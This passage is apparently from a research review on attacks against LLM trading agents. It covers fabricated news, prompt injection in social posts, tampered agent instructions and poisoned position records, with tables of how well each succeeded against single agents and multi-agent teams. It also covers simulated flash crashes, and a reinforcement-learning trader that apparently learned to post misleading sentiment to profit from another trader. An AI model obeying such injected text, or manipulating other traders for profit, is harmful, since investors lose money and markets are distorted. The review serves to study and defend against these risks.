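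In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between changed trades and losses. They tested an agent with a memory on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. Every day, their method made small changes to real news, such as to a figure or the stated cause of a price move, rather than inventing dramatic events. It then used the agent's responses to choose later changes.

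The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%), even though 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false. This rate is lower than Wang and Saxena's, probably mainly because a slightly altered figure gives less reason to trade than an arrest does. But the asset, the agent and the period also differed, so the studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

This attacker was stronger than someone who can only post news, because the method could also add text to the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that feature, the attack changed 14 decisions, while three other methods of writing false news changed between 9 and 13. With only 60 decisions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

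The agent earned 23.50% without an attack and 22.27% with the most successful one. The other three attack methods raised its return to between 39.86% and 52.73%. In a single two-month period, a changed trade was at least as likely to help as to hurt. When the researchers also gave the agent a summary of past price movements, the main attack changed only 11 decisions.

Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern in forecasts. The false articles moved forecasts in the direction the attacker chose, but average accuracy barely changed because the forecasts were right whenever that direction happened to be right. Accuracy, like profit, would therefore be a poor warning of an attack.

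## Do teams of agents stop a false signal or pass it on?

Whether a team stops a false signal depends on how its agents share information and which of them makes the final decision. When Wang and Saxena sent false items to a single agent, 75% of attempts changed its trade. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines their reports, but was 74% when the analysts debated. In other experiments, the same team could resist a false reason to sell but accept a false reason to buy. An attacker who gets inside the system can bypass most of a team's checks.

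### How a team divides the work

Most teams of agents are organized like a trading firm. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses four analyst agents, one each for a company's accounts, social media sentiment, news, and price patterns. Two researchers then debate the analysts' reports, one arguing for buying and the other against, and a facilitator records the view that prevails. A trader proposes an order, a risk team suggests adjustments, and a fund manager approves the result.

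The agents communicate mainly through short, structured reports, because details get lost or distorted in long conversations. A summary might hinder an attacker by leaving out a false claim, or help them by leaving out the word "unconfirmed".

Designers can connect the agents in several ways. Suppose a false post says that a regulator has ordered a drug company to withdraw its best-selling product.

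In a chain, a news analyst reads the post and summarizes it as a serious setback. A risk evaluator reads the summary and adds that nobody has confirmed the news. The trader receives this more cautious version.

In a team with an aggregator, three analysts read the same news and market data from different angles. The sentiment analyst reports very bad news, while the other two report sound finances and a rising share price. The aggregator combines the three reports and gives the trader a mixed picture.

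In a debate, the three analysts first form their own views, then read each other's and respond over two rounds. The sentiment analyst brings up the withdrawal, the others consider it, and by the end all three may cite it. The trader then reads the whole record, in which a single post looks like a concern shared by three analysts.

### The aggregator, the chain and the debate

Wang and Saxena tested these three arrangements on eight stocks with five types of false item, and ran each combination five times. The attacker could only post text, and the trader had the same instructions in every arrangement. They counted an attack as successful if the final action (buy, sell or hold) differed from what the single agent would have done on ordinary news.

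| Type of false item | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A concrete event, such as an arrest | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A vague shift in opinion | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

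Wang and Saxena suggest that when analysts debate, they repeat the claim, and the trader acts on it because three of them appear to agree. In the other two arrangements, a later agent checks the claim against other evidence and passes on a more cautious assessment.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The trader in the debate read the full record, while the trader behind the aggregator read a summary. A debate followed by a summary might do much better. The researchers also added a false statement that analysts had reached a consensus, which raised the attack's success rate from 83% to 100% against a single agent and from 97% to 100% against a debate. The rate against the debate had little room to rise, so this result is weak evidence about the role of agreement.

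The false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, including those in which the trader did nothing. The aggregator therefore made the trader less willing to act on the story but did not remove it. The experiment did not include a true report of a similarly dramatic event, so the 9% could reflect good judgment about false claims or caution about all surprising ones.

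The sample is also small. Each type of item had only one wording, so there were only 40 combinations of stock and item per arrangement. If each combination counts once, the true rate for the aggregator could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, and overlap between the combinations widens that range. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 75%.

A team that rarely trades could also look robust without filtering anything. To check this, Wang and Saxena rescored each team against its own decision on ordinary news. The rates became 31% for the chain, 9.5% for the aggregator and 83.5% for the debate, so the ranking held. The aggregator team also traded as often as the single agent when there was no attack, but each traded only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to detect a modest difference in how readily they trade.

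### When one vote is enough

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. The attacker tried to make the team of agents place a particular trade, either a purchase or a sale. The study measured success only on days when the team would not otherwise have made that trade.

Three analysts studied market data, social media and news, and the researchers connected them in four ways. In the first team, the analysts decided by majority vote. In the second, they revised their reports after reading each other's, and the system averaged the revised reports. The third team was a chain, and in the fourth a single decision agent read all three reports. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 when the attacker altered about a tenth of the news articles or social media posts.

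| Attack and intended trade | Majority vote | Peer revision | Chain | One decision agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated news, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Fabricated news, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Prompt injection in posts, sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Prompt injection in posts, buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |

Majority voting was the best protection against a false reason to sell and the worst against a false reason to buy, because of how the honest analysts were already voting. Two honest analysts who vote to hold outvote a misled analyst who votes to buy, but if either honest analyst already votes to buy, the misled one completes a majority. At least one honest analyst favored buying on 44.6% of the days that counted, nearly the same as the 44.2% success rate of fabricated good news. When the attacker reached two of the three analysts, the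 success rate rose to 69%.

Lu and Zhang found a similar threshold in forecasting systems. They had a model make a forecast from each article separately, then took the median. With one fabricated article, 18% of the targeted forecasts crossed the 50% mark, not far above the 12% to 13% that crossed by chance. With five, 52% crossed, because most of the individual forecasts then came from fabricated articles.

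Na and colleagues propose a rough score for how much of a false signal survives:

score = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of extra stages that process the reports before the decision, and *p* is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it does not. The score is 1 for a single decision agent, 1/2 for the chain, 1/3 for peer revision and 0 for a vote. The score is based on the assumptions that every extra stage weakens a false report and that a vote always discards a minority view.

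Both assumptions can fail. The vote fails when honest analysts disagree, and an extra stage can spread a false report instead of diluting it. With the Qwen3 model, fabricated bad news succeeded 29.0% of the time with peer revision and 16.7% with a single decision agent. The researchers also devised the score after seeing the results. It correlates well with average success across the four arrangements (0.85 for GPT-4.1), but that is based on only four data points. Across individual tests, the correlation was only 0.18.

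### Can an aggregator help if no arrangement is robust?

Na and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is inherently robust. This is compatible with the fall from 75% to 9%, because an arrangement can greatly reduce the average risk and still fail under some conditions. Both studies found that teams usually did better than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests, attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 70.2% of the time against one GPT-4.1 agent and between 29.1% and 48.1% of the time against the teams. With Qwen3 the success rate fell less, from 87.9% to between 60.1% and 82.2%.

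It is harder to explain why the design closest to an aggregator did best in one study and often did poorly in the other. One difference is that Wang and Saxena placed a separate trader after the aggregator, while Na and colleagues had a single agent combine the reports and choose the trade. Another is that all of Wang and Saxena's analysts read the false item alongside the real market data, so each could notice a conflict. Na and colleagues altered only one analyst's input, and the decision agent had to weigh that analyst's report against two others that had no reason to mention the false claim. Nobody has tested which difference matters more.

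The attacker's access also affects the comparison. With GPT-4.1, the worst results for the single decision agent, 55.7% for sales and 61.6% for purchases, came from changing the market analyst's instructions, which someone who can only post can't do. Even the fabricated news in this study required slightly more access than posting, because it replaced genuine articles instead of competing with them.

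### How far a false belief travels

A final trade shows whether an attack worked, but not where a team weakened it. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured the effect at each layer by comparing forecasts with and without the attack:

belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − forecast without attack)

A negative number means the attack made the forecasts more pessimistic. The team had analysts for social media, company accounts and news, and a coordinator combined their reports. Only the social media analyst received false posts, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts it read, depending on the test. The study covered only Apple, and even 15% is a lot for a company so widely discussed.

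When all the false posts were negative, the social media analyst's forecast shifted by −0.78 at the lowest share of such posts and −1.41 at the highest. The coordinator's forecast shifted by −0.41 and −0.59, so combining the reports removed about half the effect or slightly more. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm.

The researchers then compared several designs. The ranges below cover all five proportions of false posts, and the returns are for one month in late 2021.

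| Design | Shift in final forecast | Change in return, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping roles | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 |
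| TradingAgents | −0.15 to −0.25 | −1.7 to −2.1 |

The single agent had the largest shift and the largest losses. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with a Qwen model, the single agent again had the largest shift, but the team with one coordinator lost more at the two highest shares of false posts. Among the teams in the table, the size of the shift also predicted the loss poorly. The team with an optimistic and a pessimistic coordinator shifted almost as much as the team with one coordinator but lost far less. TradingAgents shifted the least and still lost about 2 points.

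One likely reason is that a shift matters only if it changes the trade, and a team that starts out optimistic can lose some confidence and still keep its shares. Sua and colleagues traced the agents' messages on November 5, 2021. The team with two ordinary coordinators ended up pessimistic about Apple, the team with opposing coordinators was roughly neutral, and the team with overlapping roles remained mildly optimistic.

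The TradingAgents result also complicates the case against debate, because the system's researchers debate too, and their debate weakened a false signal. Each researcher must argue an assigned side, so the optimist has a reason to keep looking for evidence against bad news. The analysts in Wang and Saxena's debate had no assigned sides and could all adopt the same story. This may explain why their debate did not weaken the false signal, but the studies also used different attacks, and only one of the TradingAgents analysts read the false posts.

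The results cover only one stock over one month, so the rankings among the better teams are uncertain. Sua and colleagues point out that a negative story could have a different effect in a falling market, where it may happen to match the facts. The Sharpe ratio is also unreliable over such a short period. For TradingAgents, it rose by 7.8 at the lowest share of false posts even though the return fell by 2.1 points.

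### Attackers inside the system

An insider, or an intruder who can change an agent's instructions or records, can attack in ways that a person posting online can't. Na and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a larger team with analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager.

| Target | What the attacker changes | Success, sell | Success, buy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| News analyst | A tenth of the articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
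| Social media analyst | A tenth of the posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | The agent's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | The agent's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A false order added to its input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

In this design the risk manager made the final decision, so no other agent could correct it. Its result therefore doesn't mean that an agent in this role is unusually easy to fool. The trader's rate may be low because an honest risk manager still reviewed its proposals. The attacks also differed from role to role, so the table doesn't show which roles are more vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* reports weaknesses in the same four roles on six technology stocks, but its design is so similar that it adds little independent evidence.

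An attacker who could only plant outside text could not match this, even by planting far more of it. Raising the share of fabricated articles in the news from 10% to 80% increased the rate at which they caused purchases only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

Attacks on the risk manager that changed a decision typically left the final value of a $100,000 account unchanged, because a sell order does nothing if the account holds no shares, and a buy order does nothing if the account is already fully invested.

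*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of a trading system instead of the members of a team, disturbing market information, strategy and records one at a time. It also describes attacks on order execution but reports no separate results for them. The tests covered about 100 large US stocks over one month, with a starting balance of $5,000 and no trading costs. One of the two agents tested chose its own tools and actions, and the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

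Fabricated news is the only one of these attacks that someone outside the system could attempt. The flexible agent earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% with no news and 5.26% with fabricated news. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with fabricated news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result. But its normal return was 0.91% or 0.99% in their other tests, so it is unclear how much the fabricated news affected it.

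The researchers disturbed the strategy by reversing key parts of the agent's instructions. They call this prompt injection, but it requires access to the instructions that ordinary outside text does not give. The flexible agent's return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%, and its number of trades rose from 47 to 391. The fixed-sequence agent's return fell only from 0.91% to 0.57%.

Attacks on the records had less predictable effects. Adding invented trades to the file that stores the flexible agent's positions cut its return to 1.88%. In another test, the researchers made the system report that this agent never owned a certain stock. The agent kept buying more, and because the price rose, its return increased to 9.83%.

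The fixed-sequence agent received the opposite error, a report that it always owned some of the stock. It kept selling shares it no longer had, building a large short position in a rising market, and lost 61% of its money. The news and the agent's instructions were genuine in this test, so better judgment about text would not have prevented the loss. A separate log still held the correct positions, and an ordinary program could have found the error by comparing that log with the report.

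## When can one false item move a whole market?

False text can move a whole market without language models, as the Associated Press tweet of 2013 and the tariff headline of 2025 showed. Automated trading could make such moves easier to cause, or deeper, if many agents react to the same item in the same way. This happens in simulations, where a few hundred agents that all own one thinly traded stock can crash it within minutes of a single false headline. Nobody has measured this in a real market, and the retail accounts now open to AI agents probably hold too little money to move a large company's shares far.

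### From one error to a falling market

A false report that misleads one trading agent costs that agent's owner money. To move a whole market, many systems must read the report and their models must react to it in the same way. The result is correlated orders, meaning that many traders all buy or all sell at the same time for the same reason.

Those orders must also arrive faster than other traders will take the opposite side. Liquidity often shrinks when prices swing, so each further sale lowers the price more. The fall can bring in sellers who never saw the report. Some have placed a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price drops to a set level, and their sales can trigger other people's stop-losses.

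Trading agents already have a lot in common. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, of which 14 read news and 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models when their designers described them. Retail customers also have few models to choose from. Roberts reported that Robinhood's own agents run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, is the usual example of the later steps, though it began without a false report. By Wang and Saxena's account, a program sold a very large position to high-frequency traders, who passed what they bought back and forth. Liquidity shrank as prices became more volatile. The market fell about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion within minutes, and recovered within the hour. Most of the programs involved worked as their designers intended, and none caused the crash alone.

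### Why more agents don't cancel a shared error

Agents' mistakes offset one another only when the mistakes are unrelated, so a large number of agents is not necessarily safer than a few.

Suppose each of *N* agents makes an error, such as buying more than the facts justify. The variance *s*² measures how large these errors typically are, and the correlation *r* measures how alike they are between any two agents. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they are identical. The variance of the average error is

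variance of average = [*N* × *s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) × *r* × *s*²] ÷ *N*²

The first part of the bracket counts each agent's own variance once. The second part counts what every agent's error has in common with every other agent's. Simplifying gives

variance of average = (1 − *r*)*s*² ÷ *N* + *r* × *s*²

The first term shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, because agents who buy too much offset those who buy too little. The second term does not depend on *N*, because adding more agents who make the same mistake leaves the average mistake unchanged.

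*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates both quantities for language models making trading decisions. A single model had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of average if errors were unrelated | Variance of average with a correlation of 0.48 |
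|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000021 | 0.0100 |

On these figures, even an unlimited number of agents would be about as reliable as two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Correlated errors can have a large effect on prices because prices respond to the total of everyone's orders. If the errors of 10,000 agents had a correlation of 0.48, their combined error would typically be about 70 times larger than if the errors were unrelated.

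### How alike are the models?

Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

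Two models' remaining trades were more alike when the models were more capable on general benchmarks. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. A broker that offers models from several companies may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

The researchers acknowledge that not all of the remaining trades are mistakes. If every model buys less when a stock is volatile, their behavior is correlated but may be sensible. The evidence for a link with capability is also weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of the pairs. The models ranged from a small version of Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weak model that answers erratically will not resemble any other. The result could therefore partly reflect erratic answers from weak models rather than similarity among strong ones. But it fits other research that Ross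 and colleagues cite, in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agents can also err together because they read the same things. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of an agent's error into a part that comes from its model family (*a*), a part that comes from surroundings all agents share, such as the news (*p*), and a part unique to that agent (*u*). The correlation between two agents is then

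same model family: *r* = (*a* + *p*) ÷ (*a* + *p* + *u*)

different model families: *r* = *p* ÷ (*a* + *p* + *u*)

Suppose *a* is 2, *p* is 3 and *u* is 5. The correlation between agents' errors is 0.5 within a model family and 0.3 between families, so mixing models helps. If a false story raises *p* to 13, the correlations rise to 0.75 and 0.65. Mixing models then helps much less, because the agents' main source of error is the story they have all read.

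### Good and bad information in a simulated market

Agreement between agents is useful when their information is right. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest were language-model agents given a rough estimate of the true value. As the share of agents rose, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a weak test, though, because agents that know roughly what the asset is worth should easily price it better than traders who place random orders.

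The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. This time the pricing error rose with the share of agents. In a market with only agents, it was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. When the true value jumped, many agents decided that the asset was overpriced and sold it. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

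This is much more than one false item. The comments were unanimous, they never stopped, and nobody denied them. They also included instructions to the agents to trade on the lower figure, which makes them partly prompt injection. A real rumor would rarely have all these advantages.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the claim in the paper's title. Each simulated market used copies of a single model, so the results show what happens when identical agents are misled, but not that similarity between different capable models makes a market riskier. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest share of correct orders, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

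### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested a single false headline, starting from the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models had usually sold everything after an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. Luna and DeepSeek also sold most of the time when the headline was about a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

The models' responses differed more for some past hoaxes, such as the AP tweet, which Luna mostly ignored. After a 2022 tweet impersonating the drugmaker Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna never. The danger to a market therefore depends on both the story and the models.

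The researchers then built a market in which hundreds of simulated agents bought and sold with the frequencies they had measured. It trades one stock for an hour, and the price changes every second:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

The stock is always worth $100. Other traders, who know this, buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling one share lowers the price by $0.0004 in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when prices have been volatile, an assumption based on 2010.

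Each agent owns 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, roughly how long the TradingAgents software took in the researchers' timing test. The agents don't all decide at once, so their orders arrive over about four minutes. An agent that decides to sell puts all its shares into one order.

The speed of selling matters more than the amount. The price stops falling once the other traders buy as fast as the sellers sell, which gives a rule of thumb:

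fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents together also own 120,000 shares, but the headline reaches about 93% of the agents, and those agents sell within four minutes. They sell about 467 shares per second, so the price should fall by $5.80. The average fall in the simulation was larger, about 9.6%, probably because the agents place large single orders that arrive unevenly and make the price more volatile.

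Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the true value within the hour. When the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 400 agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents followed. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%.

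The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold. With 400 agents, their owners lost an average of 5.2% compared with keeping the shares.

### Which assumptions matter?

Timing is the most important assumption. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but with 600 agents the rate rose back to 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. When only half of the agents received the headline, markets with 200 agents never crashed and those with 400 always did.

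Varying the agents did not reliably prevent crashes. With 200 agents, a mixture of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs, since all three usually sell on this headline. When 200 DeepSeek agents were split among five investing styles, the crash rate fell to 4% because the long-term and value investors held their shares, but 400 agents still crashed the market in every run.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash grows in proportion to the market's depth. In a market ten times as deep, 2,000 agents rarely caused a crash and 3,000 almost always did.

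The simulation may also be too optimistic, because its other traders know that the stock is worth $100 and keep buying as it falls. Real buyers would not know whether the SEC investigation was genuine, and some would probably wait for the company to respond. The price could then fall further and take longer to recover, as United's did in 2008.

### A crash that needs no attacker

Agents can also make a fall worse by reacting to the price alone. Luna never did this. DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was showing a loss. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but it often bought more after a fall if it had just bought its shares.

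Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, in which a program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. It fell further with the agents because the initial drop put their positions at a loss and led some to sell, which lowered the price for the rest.

The larger figure applies only to DeepSeek. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, 12.8% with a mixture of the three models, and 9.2% with Luna. The DeepSeek figure is also based on only nine answers for each market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers to see how much chance affected the figure, most results were between 15.8% and 18.1%.

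When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall was larger, reaching 35.9%, because the agents sold into the decline sooner.

Ordinary stop-losses create the same loop even when no model makes a judgment. When the simulated agents had orders that sold automatically at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. In the same simulation, controls that stopped agents from trading, rather than making them sell, kept them from deepening the crash.

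### How much money could real agents move?

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena found that each item of false good news led an agent to put about $16,000 into a stock. If every one of the 150,000 customers who had opened agent accounts by September, according to Robinhood, had an agent that did the same, the total would be

150,000 × $16,000 = $2.4 billion

The true figure is probably far lower than $2.4 billion. The test accounts had $20,000 each to spend, half of it borrowed, while all of Robinhood's agent accounts together held a little over $250 million in October, or just over a tenth of the $2.4 billion. Even if every customer could borrow as much as they had deposited, and every agent spent 80% of the total, the orders would come to about $400 million.

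Many of those orders would never happen. Some accounts may be inactive, some customers approve each trade, and the agents follow different instructions and read different news. Suppose a quarter of the money belongs to agents that would see the item and could trade on it without approval. If 62% of those agents act on it, which was the success rate for fabricated news in the main experiment, the total falls to about $62 million.

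That would be a small part of normal trading in a company like Nvidia, but it could be a large part in a thinly traded stock. The 400 agents in the simulation together owned just $12 million of shares.

But so many real agents are unlikely to own the same obscure stock. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents could crash a stock five times as easy to trade as the one in their main simulation, and point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. Each simulated agent has $30,000 in that stock, however, so 1,500 of them own $45 million of it, or about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Real accounts average roughly $1,700, so more than 26,000 customers would have to put everything into one company to own that much.

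False good news avoids this difficulty, because an agent needs only cash to buy. A sudden rise in a small stock therefore seems more likely than a crash, at least when the agents trade for retail investors. The simulation, however, tested only a false headline that led agents to sell.

Options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, could make the risk larger than these sums suggest. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that its US customers could let agents trade them. With a small payment for an option, a trader can control a much larger amount of stock. The dealers who sell options often buy or sell the shares to protect themselves, so agents' orders for options can move the share price as well.

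The other is professional money. The $2.4 billion covers one broker's retail customers, but hedge funds and banks trade far larger sums. There is no public figure for how much of their trading depends on language models reading the news, so nobody can put an upper limit on the orders one false item could cause.

The simulated market also has only one asset, so it can't show whether a fall in one company's stock would spread to others. The real false items that moved the S&P 500 were about events that would have affected every company, such as an attack on the White House or a change in tariffs.

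### Do language models follow the crowd?

Some of the best evidence against the fear of correlated trading comes from the Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment on herding, which means ignoring one's own information and copying other traders. They replaced the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.

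The traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the price and all earlier trades. The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade whatever their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

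Part of this independence was a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal and ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one case, after four sales had pushed the price down to about 15, an agent with a bad signal calculated the asset was worth 30 and bought it, although the earlier sales suggested it was worthless. Once Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore get more herding than the main results suggest.

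The experiment also leaves out the main danger from false news, which is that a false headline gives everyone the same signal. Each trader in the experiment had a private signal, so traders who followed their own signals often did different things. After a false headline, agents that never copy one another would still all sell, because each would be following its own information. Hansen and Lee did not study the risk from many firms using the same models, which they treat as a separate question.

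In a side experiment, researchers labeled good signals red and bad signals green, the reverse of the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded in the wrong direction every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If thousands of agents had used the older model, they would all have made the same mistake at once.

Simulated markets also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices close to an asset's real value and produced fewer bubbles and crashes than people do. But their portfolios also ended up more alike, a sign that their strategies varied less. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found pronounced human-like tendencies in AI traders that together produced familiar market-wide patterns. The AI traders also acted on their stated expectations much more consistently than people usually do, so an agent that believes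 a false report is likely to trade on it, while a person may hesitate or forget to act.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. Xia and colleagues note that there are no large-scale studies of the combined effect of many agents on a market, and Ren and colleagues found no studies that measured herding among agents in live trading. Brokers could begin to fill this gap with records they already have. After the next false report, they could compare agents with customers who place their own orders, looking at how many in each group traded the affected stock in the same minutes, in which direction and how quickly.

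## Could a trading system learn to mislead other traders itself?

In simulations, programs rewarded only for profit have learned to move a price and then trade against those who followed the move. Nobody has publicly documented a system learning to do this in a real market. In an early experiment where such a program could also write social media posts, its profit rose by about 50%, but chance could explain much of that rise.

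### Why a profit objective can reward manipulation

Suppose a trading program owns 1,000 shares worth $100 each and can post on social media. It posts an enthusiastic comment about the company, a trader who follows online sentiment buys, and the price rises to $100.20. The program sells and makes $200. It would have made the same $200 by correctly forecasting a rise it did nothing to cause. A reward based on profit is the same in both cases, so a program can learn to manipulate other traders without being told to.

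It can do so through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that pay. In a common version called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and updates it after every try:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *γ* × value of the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight on the latest experience and *γ* is the weight on future profit. A post earns nothing by itself, but it may leave the program holding shares worth $200 more. If *α* is 0.1, *γ* is 1 and the estimated value of posting starts at zero, one such experience raises it to $20, and repetition moves it toward $200. The program can learn this without any information about what the post means or whether anyone believed it.

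### A trader that could post

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulated market in which a trading system could learn to mislead other traders. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund on five different days. About every 30 seconds, a reinforcement-learning trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and set a number for how positive or negative its next post should be. A small language model then wrote the post. The trader's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

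The target was a simpler program that traded about once a minute. It read a random sample of recent posts, scored each with a sentiment model, and bought or sold according to the strongest overall sentiment. Language models had written the rest of the feed in advance, based on the real orders.

Byrd tested each trader alone, then both together, first with the learner's posts turned off and then with them turned on. The table shows average profits per test, calculated from the published results for each stock.

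| Experiment | Learning trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each trader alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both, without the learner's posts | $533 | −$17 |
| Both, with the learner's posts | $803 | −$20 |

Posting coincided with a 50% rise in the learner's profit. Byrd concludes that it had learned to set the tone of its posts so that the sentiment trader would place orders that benefited it. Ren and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their survey of trading agents.

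The sentiment trader's losses make this explanation less certain. The learner gained an extra $270, but the trader it had supposedly misled lost only about $2 more. The rest must have come from trading against the replayed orders. This is possible because a misled buyer can raise the price at which the learner sells to someone else. But the learner added only about two posts a minute to a feed that had roughly 100 others, so its posts were about 2% of what the sentiment trader read, unless the simulation gave them extra weight.

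The results also varied a lot between trials. If the 180 trials in each of the last two experiments are independent, the $270 difference has a standard error of about $200, so it could easily be due to chance. Profit rose for seven of the nine stocks and funds, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. For Tesla, the learner's average profit had already risen from $164 to $826 between the first two experiments, although it could not post in either. Comparing trials on the same stock and day might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test.

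A further control, in which the learner posted with a random tone, could have helped. If the learner had still earned just as much, its choice of tone could not explain the gain. The paper also gives no figures on whether favorable posts tended to come before sales.

Even if the effect is real, it might not last, because Byrd trained and tested the learner on the same hour of trading. When the learner was tested alone on a later half hour, its average profit fell from more than $500 to $20. The sentiment trader never learned to ignore misleading posts, and neither trader paid fixed trading costs, which would matter for a program that can trade 120 times an hour. The experiment shows how a learning trader could gain the means to manipulate others through text, but it is weak evidence that this one succeeded.

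### Manipulation through trades alone

A program can also move a price without writing anything. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market where large orders move the price less, per share, than small ones:

lasting price change = *θ* × (order size)^*δ*

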